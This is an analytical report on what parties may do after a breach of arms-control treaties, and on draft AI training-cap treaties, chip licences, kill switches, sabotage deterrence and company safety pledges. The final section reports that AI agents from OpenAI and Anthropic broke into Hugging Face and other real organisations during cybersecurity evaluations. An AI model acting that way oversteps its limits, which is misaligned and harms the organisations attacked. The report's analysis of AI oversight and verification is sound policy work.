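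This was close to a model example of a matching response. In March the United States confirmed that Russia would not send its data, and only then withheld its own. It gave advance notice of its measures and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. Withholding data is easy to reverse. The telemetry measure was mostly symbolic, because the treaty required an exchange only for launches both sides had agreed on, and they had agreed on none.

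The measures imposed little loss on Russia, which had not given notice of an inspection in the United States since February 2020. Acton pointed out in 2014 that Russian analysts could follow American nuclear forces in the newspapers, while the Russian press revealed much less about Russia's. An equal loss of official information therefore hurt the United States more, and the United States gave back some of the information it had withheld when it published its totals in May. A could face the same imbalance under a training cap if its companies announced their new models and data centres and B's did not.

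On 2 June 2023 a State Department official said that Moscow had recently "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Most of the American measures were only a day old, so the statement is weak evidence of their effect. But Russia never readmitted the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Russia's conditions for returning to New START included an end to American support for Ukraine. Withholding lists of missiles was therefore unlikely to persuade Russia to return.

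### Keeping the limits without inspections

The United States also kept to the limits and had to judge from a distance whether Russia was doing the same. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

Satellite images show enough to count missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The inspections had dealt with this by sampling. When American inspectors arrived at a base, the Russians declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year.

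If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, or roughly 50 missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of them within a year. If it had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10%. Inspections were therefore much more likely to expose a large deception than a handful of extra warheads.

The US Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but judged that it might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American security. It conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. But without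 them, it could no longer check its own intelligence against Russia's declared figures, and Russia had one less reason to declare honestly.

| Period | What the United States could observe in Russia | What Russia could observe in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2020 | Satellite images, inspections, data and notifications | The same |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Satellite images, data and notifications | The same |
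| March to May 2023 | Satellite images and launch notices | Satellite images, notifications and, from 15 May, overall totals |
| June 2023 to February 2026 | Satellite images and launch notices | Satellite images, launch notices and exercise notices |
| After New START expired | Satellite images, without the treaty's ban on concealment, and any launch notices Russia still sends | The same from the American side |

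The table leaves out spying and published sources, and the published sources favoured Russia. The table also helps explain why Washington treated the two treaties differently. The United States lost no inspections by leaving the INF Treaty, because those had ended in 2001. Until New START expired, it still offered a chance of getting inspectors back into Russian bases.

The limits were tolerable without inspections mainly because a few extra warheads made little difference and a large increase would have taken time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and realistically 400 to 500 at sea, though the theoretical maximum at sea is higher. Loading the American submarines would take many months because each one would have to return to port,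 but either side could arm its bombers fairly quickly.

A training cap would be much harder to observe from outside. Satellites could find B's data centres and help A estimate their power use, but could not show what the chips were computing. B could start a forbidden run by changing the software, without bringing anything into port, and could finish it in about a month if enough sites worked together. If inspections on both sides had ended, A might not learn of the run until B used the model.

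### The offer of another year

New START could be extended only once, and the parties had already extended it in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), he also wanted Washington to avoid steps that would upset the nuclear balance, particularly a build-up of missile defences. The offer did not include verification. Trump called it a good idea, but according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry said on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply.

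The treaty expired the next day. Trump said he wanted a new and better one, and PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026) reported that he opposed keeping the old limits. American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed informally observing them for at least another six months. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) quoted Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", although Putin's own offer had been for informal restraint.

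On 11 February Foreign Minister Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did not exceed them. Similar conditional promises had kept SALT II's limits in place in the 1980s, but this time the United States made no promise in return. Russia's promise was also harder to check, because the New START limit that Russia had nearly reached was on warheads, while SALT II mostly limited launchers, which satellites can count.

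The United States had some reason to accept Putin's offer even without inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if both sides began adding them. The United States would need many months to load more warheads onto its submarines, so it would have given up little by keeping to the limits for another year. But accepting would have rewarded Russia for separating the limits from the inspections, and the condition on missile defence could have caused a new dispute.

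The Trump administration's stated objections were mostly about what the treaty left out. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, complained that it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. He added that the United States had undeployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it. American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva on 23 February and planned a similar meeting the next day with China, which had already refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage.

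Peskov was still calling for urgent talks on 20 October, and Washington had not answered the Russian offer, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also found no steps towards limits in the declaration, but reported that Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

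## What draft AI treaties do after a breach, 2023–2026

New START and the CFE Treaty had no clause on suspension, so the parties argued about their rights after one of them had already stopped complying. An AI treaty could settle those rights in advance. Researchers have published several drafts since 2023, but no government has adopted any. Most of the drafts cover thresholds and inspections in much more detail than what an injured party may do.

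The most detailed draft appeared in November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system could cause human extinction wherever it was built. Their draft therefore treats a breach mainly as a danger to everyone, including the violator, whereas the disputes over missiles and tanks were mostly about one side gaining an advantage.

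### Thresholds and presumed intent

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the example of A and B. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of an existing model, which makes it harder to use one permitted run as the starting point for another. Developers passed the main limit some time ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the draft, people could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

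The draft would require any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient, because the number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. A few researchers could therefore breach the agreement in a way that counting chips would not reveal.

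Under the draft's definitions, if somebody exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the aim was superintelligence. A run that went 2% over because B's engineers miscounted falls under the same presumption as a secret weapons project. A party that discovers an over-limit run must report it and halt it, and may resume only with approval. But the draft does not promise lighter treatment to a party that reports itself, so B has less reason to admit a breach than it should.

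### Whether the accused can block an inspection

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would set policy and would initially have only two members, the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body would gather information, monitor training and propose changes to the rules.

If A suspects B of a violation, it notifies B, the Council and the head of the Technical Body. B must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If A is not satisfied, it can ask the Council to investigate, including by a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for a challenge inspection, B has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

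Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the Council has no deadline for its decision, and 5,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

The Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. If A and B are the United States and China, B can veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft also requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, which seems to include a finding that B broke the agreement. The articles on the Council, inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside. Even after approving an inspection, B could object to particular inspectors. These rules would let the Council act quickly against a country without a seat, but they work between the two leading powers only if the accused cooperates.

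A would still have other sources of information. The Technical Body must give everything it receives to both the United States and China, and each country runs its own verification using its intelligence services. The parties promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

A would also have some leverage over B's legal training. Every run between the two thresholds needs prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may withhold it. If B blocked an inspection, A could refuse to approve B's runs in that range until B opened the site. Scher and colleagues do not suggest using the rule this way, and B could do the same to A. But it is probably the best measured response their text allows, because A could reverse it in a day and nobody would have to train a forbidden model.

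Such a treaty can be written without the veto. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a halt, has an undated variant called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its deadlines and penalties are nearly the same, but its Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected countries. Eight votes are enough to approve an inspection, so B could block one only if seven other members also withheld their support. B could still object to individual inspectors.

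The United States and China would be less likely to sign this version, because it would let other countries vote to send inspectors into their most sensitive computing sites. Scher and colleagues say their own rules reflect the two countries' dominance in AI. Those rules are realistic, but they leave the Council unable to settle the dispute most likely to destroy the agreement.

### Protective actions and the use of force

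If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

Any party with credible evidence that a state or another actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, may act alone without the Council's permission. It may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. The response must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government.

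The action must end once the coalition certifies the forbidden work has stopped, B verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips, or A decides the threat has passed. The Council reviews whether the action complies with these rules. But if A sits on the Council, it can presumably block a finding against itself, just as B could.

The consensus rule therefore makes the mildest responses difficult, because A needs B's consent to inspect a suspicious building. It leaves the harshest responses, such as bombing that building, to one government's judgment.

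Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state it because they think a clear threat deters better, and because stating it lets them set limits on the use of force. They also argue that states will protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms.

The draft's legal basis for using force is weak. It relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to attacks that are about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, even if the resulting model might be dangerous. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft also authorises force against countries that never joined, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not agreed to it. Governments that do not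 share the fear of superintelligence could see the arrangement as a power grab by the two strongest countries.

The standard of proof is another weakness. The state that wants to act decides whether its own evidence is credible, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003. The presumption about intent makes a mistake more dangerous, because A would have to show only that B had exceeded a limit, not what B was trying to build.

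The other parties, which would include B, promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocations and not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed country that has already broken the cap seems unlikely to keep that promise while foreign missiles are hitting its data centres.

The draft's precedents include the 1998 air strikes on Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. Scher and colleagues note that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it works. These two are discouraging, because Iraq became less cooperative after the strikes and the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could leave A with the same uncertainty, since B might have copied the model elsewhere. Force is therefore much more likely to succeed against an unfinished training run than against a finished model.

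### A's own limits, and the terms for leaving

The articles on disputes and protective actions do not allow A to exceed the cap because B has. This fits the draft's purpose, since a second very large model would add to the danger. The draft also does not give A a lesser right, such as withholding its chip records until B complies again.

A could still invoke Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention. But the agreement's preamble and first article describe superintelligence as a threat to everyone, so A would struggle to argue that B's model had removed A's reasons for restraint. A would have a better case for suspending the parts of the agreement meant to reassure B, such as B's access to A's sites.

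Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project succeeding despite the agreement against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Under the draft, a party could take the second course only by withdrawing. It may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period, it must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy forbidden systems. It must also hand its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it may still be subject to protective actions.

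These terms make withdrawal almost useless as a response to a breach. A would have to give up its chips while B kept its own and perhaps a forbidden model. A would probably ignore the clause and claim that B's breach had released it from its obligations. The clause is better suited to a country that wants to leave in order to race, but that country would have the most reason to violate the clause.

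Scher and colleagues say that these requirements go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also point out that the threat of sanctions did not keep North Korea in the NPT. In a later online discussion, one of them wrote that the group had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms, expected much negotiation over them, and had little confidence in the ones it had chosen. The same author thought the wider incentives would matter more. If the major powers were frightened enough to sign, countries that stayed out or left would lose access to AI chips or risk attacks on their projects, which few would find attractive. This argument is plausible for most countries but does not help much if the United States or China leaves.

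### Finke's case for four months

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a notice period a third as long, at four months. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a training cap, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. The signatories should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke chose four months because the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about that long, although the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months. His notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 existing agreements in an earlier study. He warns that the figure would change if construction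 became faster or if the signatories could reliably monitor chips elsewhere.

The argument does not apply to a breach by another signatory. B would already have its data centres, so their construction would not warn A, and B could finish a forbidden run well before A's notice expired. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States had to wait a year while China trained freely, it could lose that lead before it was allowed to respond. A four-month wait would still leave it some of the lead.

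But a shorter notice period would also make it easier for B to leave, and the remaining parties would have less time to talk it out of leaving or prepare for its departure. A treaty could set a long notice period for ordinary withdrawal and a short one after an independent body had confirmed a breach, but none of these drafts does.

Finke expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply, because he assumes the material penalties would be minor. He adds that reputation matters most when countries still gain from trade with one another, and that advanced AI might reduce those gains. He also thinks a party is more likely to cheat if the agreement leaves it too little freedom, which is an argument against requiring a party to give up its chips when it leaves.

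Overall, Finke recommends a cap for a fixed period, during which parties could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. After that, an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke notes that developers who expect the cap to lapse could use the time before expiry to prepare for larger runs. This resembles the last-round problem in repeated games, although in his plan the agreement need not end when the period does.

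### Two drafts that leave the response open

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) predates MIRI's draft and contains far less on enforcement. It sets the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires safeguards above 10²¹. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications. Governments would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council and settle disputes among themselves by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to verify compliance, so the agency might not exist when the first dispute arose.

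The text has no clause on breach or suspension, so A would have to rely on Article 60 and the law of countermeasures, or could leave on six months' notice without surrendering anything. A report to the Security Council would achieve little against the United States or China, which can both veto its resolutions.

Two of the treaty's provisions would still help after a breach. Each country must prepare and test an emergency plan for halting a dangerous run on its territory, and the leaders must have a hotline. If a company in B broke the limit without its government's approval, B could stop the run and tell A before A had decided how to respond. The treaty also bans possessing or using a forbidden model, so both sides would know that B had to delete the model to return to compliance. The MIRI draft's articles on remedies and protective actions do not mention deletion, although the model may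 be the most dangerous thing B has left.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a different trigger. Its treaty would let developers exceed a compute threshold if they accept audits. It would require a pause only if the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, conclude that a particular model poses an unacceptable risk. Governments must then ensure that the model's development stops. B would break the treaty by failing to stop a dangerous project, rather than by training a large model.

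This avoids penalising a harmless run, but it makes a breach harder to establish. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that safety testing is an immature science. They cite an argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. They also report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, so A might have to accept the opinion of B's institute on B's model. The treaty's recommended provisions make each government responsible for enforcement but set no penalty for a government that refuses.

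Trade restrictions could serve as the penalty for a breach. Scholefield and colleagues review a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries. To keep their certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Within each country, companies would need a licence for large training runs, and data-centre operators could refuse to serve companies without one. If B lost its certificate after a breach, the restrictions would mainly hurt B, and the body could lift them once B complied again. Other members would have a reason to enforce the restrictions, since they could lose their own certificates if they kept trading with B. This is similar to Axelrod's finding that norms last when players also punish those who fail to punish. But B's trading partners would have to be willing to lose its business, which would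 be difficult if B were China or the United States.

### Licences and kill switches

Some proposals would use the hardware to prevent or stop a forbidden training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and regulatory controls that would prevent training above a critical threshold anywhere in the world.

Scher and colleagues mention three such controls as possible additions to their withdrawal terms but leave them out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could have locks that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the centres if the owner withdrew.

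The licences would be the most useful of these for restoring an agreement. They reverse the default much as snapback does, because B's chips stop working unless the others renew the licences. A would not need to win a vote or use force, and could renew the licences as soon as B complied. A kill switch with permanent effects would be hard to justify as a countermeasure, and could be dangerous in a crisis because each side might want to shut off the other's chips before losing its own.

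Licences also have serious drawbacks. Refusing to renew them would stop the permitted uses of B's chips along with the forbidden ones, and a false alarm could shut down services that millions of people depend on. Issuing a separate licence for each cluster would reduce the damage. A might also threaten to withhold licences in a dispute over trade or territory, and B will consider that risk before signing. Scholefield and colleagues note that controls built into hardware need more research and could require owners to replace or modify existing chips. Until that happens, B could train on old chips that have no lock.

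Even without locks, the parties could slow cheating by destroying most existing chips and the equipment for making more. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They reject this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and accept a much shorter breakout time instead.

### Consequences agreed in advance

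The MIRI draft lists penalties without matching them to particular violations. In August 2026, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argued in *Proving the Negative* that the parties should agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. He called for graduated consequences, such as tighter inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access, but did not say which breach should lead to which consequence.

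He has in mind an agreement weaker than a cap, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it, but could train models as large as they liked. A breach would be easier to repair. If B hid a run, it could declare the run late, hand over the records and admit monitors, and the model would then be legal. Under a cap, B would still have a model it wasn't allowed to train, even after making the same disclosures.

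Graduated consequences would avoid the all-or-nothing penalty of snapback. For a cap, the parties might agree that a run up to, say, 5% over the limit leads to extra inspections, that a larger one also cuts off the violator's access to foreign chips, and that refusing inspectors counts as a large breach until the violator lets them in. Such a schedule would reduce the uncertainty about A's response that weakened deterrence so much in Iklé's arithmetic. But B would also know how far it could go before the consequences became severe, so the first penalty would have to outweigh what B could gain from a small breach.

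The schedule works only if the monitors find the breach in time. Daley points out that discovering a run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips that report on their work during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

But better monitoring could make agreement harder. A can use the records that show whether B has complied to learn how B's laboratories work and how quickly B could mobilise its chips. B then wants to release less, which leaves A less certain, and A's domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones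 that needed inspections. Similarly, two governments could agree on a schedule of penalties and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to apply it.

Daley wants the two sides to start testing monitoring systems together before they negotiate, measuring how much each system detects and how much sensitive information it exposes. He also wants a jointly trusted panel to examine possible ways of cheating and publish how much uncertainty remains. This could also help with enforcement, because the parties would know before a dispute how often a compliant site is likely to appear in breach.

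### Sabotage without a treaty

States could also deter one another without agreeing on any limit. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state bid aggressively for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

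The threat of sabotage does not depend on a Council, a vote or a finding of breach, so B cannot use procedure to delay it. Sabotage would also deny B the project itself, whereas sanctions would reduce B's other income but leave it with the model. If the sabotage succeeded early enough, B would not keep the advantage that Iklé worried about.

However, the sabotage proposal sets no agreed limit, whereas a training cap gives both sides a number by which to judge a violation. A has to judge when an ordinary commercial project has become a bid for dominance, and B has to guess where A will draw the line. AI developers improve their models in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. B would also have good reason to hide and disperse its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Because B would have broken no promise, A could not defend sabotage as a countermeasure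 unless B had wronged it in some other way.

The MIRI draft in effect combines a treaty with deterrence by sabotage, by attaching the threat of sabotage to a written limit and to conditions for stopping. That is an improvement, because B would know what would provoke an attack and how to end it. The treaty would still be safer if A could inspect the suspicious site first.

### The proposals compared

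Several drafts do not say how a violator returns to good standing, and in those cases the last column gives the most natural reading.

| Proposal | Who decides | How fast | What is suspended | How a violator returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Council remedies | The United States and China, by consensus | Explanation within 5 days; access within 24 hours of the Council's call; no deadline for the Council | Some of the violator's AI activities or hardware use; the injured party's cap stands | By meeting the Council's demands |
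| Scher and colleagues, protective actions | Any party alone, with a review by the Council | At once in an emergency | No treaty limits; the acting state may disable the violator's project | By verifiably stopping the work or giving up the chips |
| If Anyone Builds It | A Council of 15, by majority; any party alone for protective actions | The same deadlines | The same | The same |
| Miotti | The parties, by negotiation; the Security Council receives reports | No deadline; withdrawal takes 6 months | Nothing under the treaty's own terms | By deleting the forbidden model |
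| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes judge the risk; the developer's government enforces the pause | No deadline | Development of the dangerous model | By pausing until the institutes accept the risk |
| Chip licences | Any country whose approval the chips need | At the next renewal | Use of the violator's chips | By complying, after which the others renew |
| Finke, withdrawal | The country that leaves | 4 months | All the leaver's obligations, permanently | No procedure; a leaver would have to rejoin |
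| Daley | The parties, in advance; a joint secretariat checks the evidence | Preferably during the run | Market access, for example, in proportion to the breach | By declaring the run and admitting monitors |
| Sabotage without a treaty | Each state alone | Whenever a rival feels threatened | Nothing, since there are no agreed limits | By abandoning the project |

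## Company pledges and government talks on AI limits, 2025–2026

No government has adopted any of the treaty drafts, but the largest AI developers have published limits they set for themselves. These limits depend mainly on what a model can do, not on how much computation was used to train it. Developers promise not to release a model, or in some cases not to continue developing it, until its safeguards are good enough for its abilities. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic have also stated what they may do if a competitor takes fewer precautions. These statements are the closest existing equivalent to a breach clause, although neither company made its promise to the other.

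### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model creates a new kind of threat, its capability is "Critical" and it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

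The clause on competitors applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but it must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm.

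Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. One problem is that the conditions become easier to meet as the rival behaves worse, because once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, OpenAI adds less to the overall risk by relaxing its own. Another is that if every company had this clause, each could reduce its precautions until they were slightly better than the worst in the industry. In the clause's favour, OpenAI would have to announce the lower standard publicly before anyone could mistake it for the old one. It would also have to raise its safeguards again if the rival improved, provided the last condition continues to apply after the change.

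In treaty terms, this is slightly less than a matching response, and it would do little to deter a rival. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, so a rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips. If OpenAI responded by cutting its overhead to 5%, the rival would still be slightly ahead, so it would gain from Iklé's bet.

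OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival has failed. An internal group advises, the chief executive or a deputy makes the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it. The accused company has no right to a hearing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but *Path to Astra*, its 1 September announcement about a new model, still linked to the April 2025 version.

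Google DeepMind has been vaguer, writing in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's conditional delay

The safety levels in Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

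Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause. A training cap would similarly discourage parties from reporting their own overruns if those who did faced the full penalty.

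The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. The first three rows of the table come from an appendix to the policy, and the last row shows the case they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly nobody else soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
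| All competitors with such models, or soon to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one competitor cannot show that its model is safe | Nothing specific | No |

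In the policy's July version, Anthropic treats a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises may therefore not apply until very late in AI development. In April, the company had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This covers the last row of the table but does not commit the company to pausing.

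When little is known about what competitors are doing, OpenAI remains bound by its pledge but Anthropic does not. OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has failed on safety. Anthropic promises to delay in a close race only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are being careful. Anthropic's condition is also hard to meet because it covers every relevant competitor. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of producing convincing evidence, the chance that all five would do so is about 33%.

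Critics of the change argued that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have made it conditional from the start if it meant that. Defenders answered that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. Both points seem fair, because a careful reader could have found the reservation, but people were relying on the promise. They could not have held Anthropic to it, because its board can change the policy after consulting a separate trust. The company revised the new version four times between April and July 2026. Changing the voluntary policy does not change Anthropic's duties under laws such as California's SB 53, because the company handles those in other documents.

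### How a conditional pledge differs from a treaty duty

If B breaches a treaty, A is still bound by the cap until it invokes the breach. If A had instead promised to keep to the cap only while B did, its promise would lapse as soon as B trained a model above the cap. A would not need to show that the breach was material or keep its response proportionate. Reagan took this position when he ended interim restraint under SALT II.

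Governments can make conditional pledges without ratification and renew them just as easily once the other side returns to compliance. Such pledges also give the rival less reason to doubt that a breach will have consequences. But a pledge can lapse by mistake, and the risk grows with the number of parties. Suppose ten states each promise to observe a cap as long as all the others do, and each has a 1% chance in any half-year of wrongly appearing to break it. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 10% per half-year. If every pledge lapsed at the first apparent breach, the cap would last about five years on average even if nobody cheated. Under a treaty, the same false alarm would have no legal effect until somebody acted on it.

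Another weakness of the company clauses is that neither includes a procedure for restoring the common standard. They protect the companies from competing at a disadvantage by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards, and Anthropic decline to delay, without asking the rival to change anything. A state's countermeasures, by contrast, must aim to bring the violator back into compliance.

### The pauses of 2026

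In the summer and autumn of 2026 both companies stopped some of their own training, mostly for reasons unrelated to their rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Four days later it designated Astra, its newest model, as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

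Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

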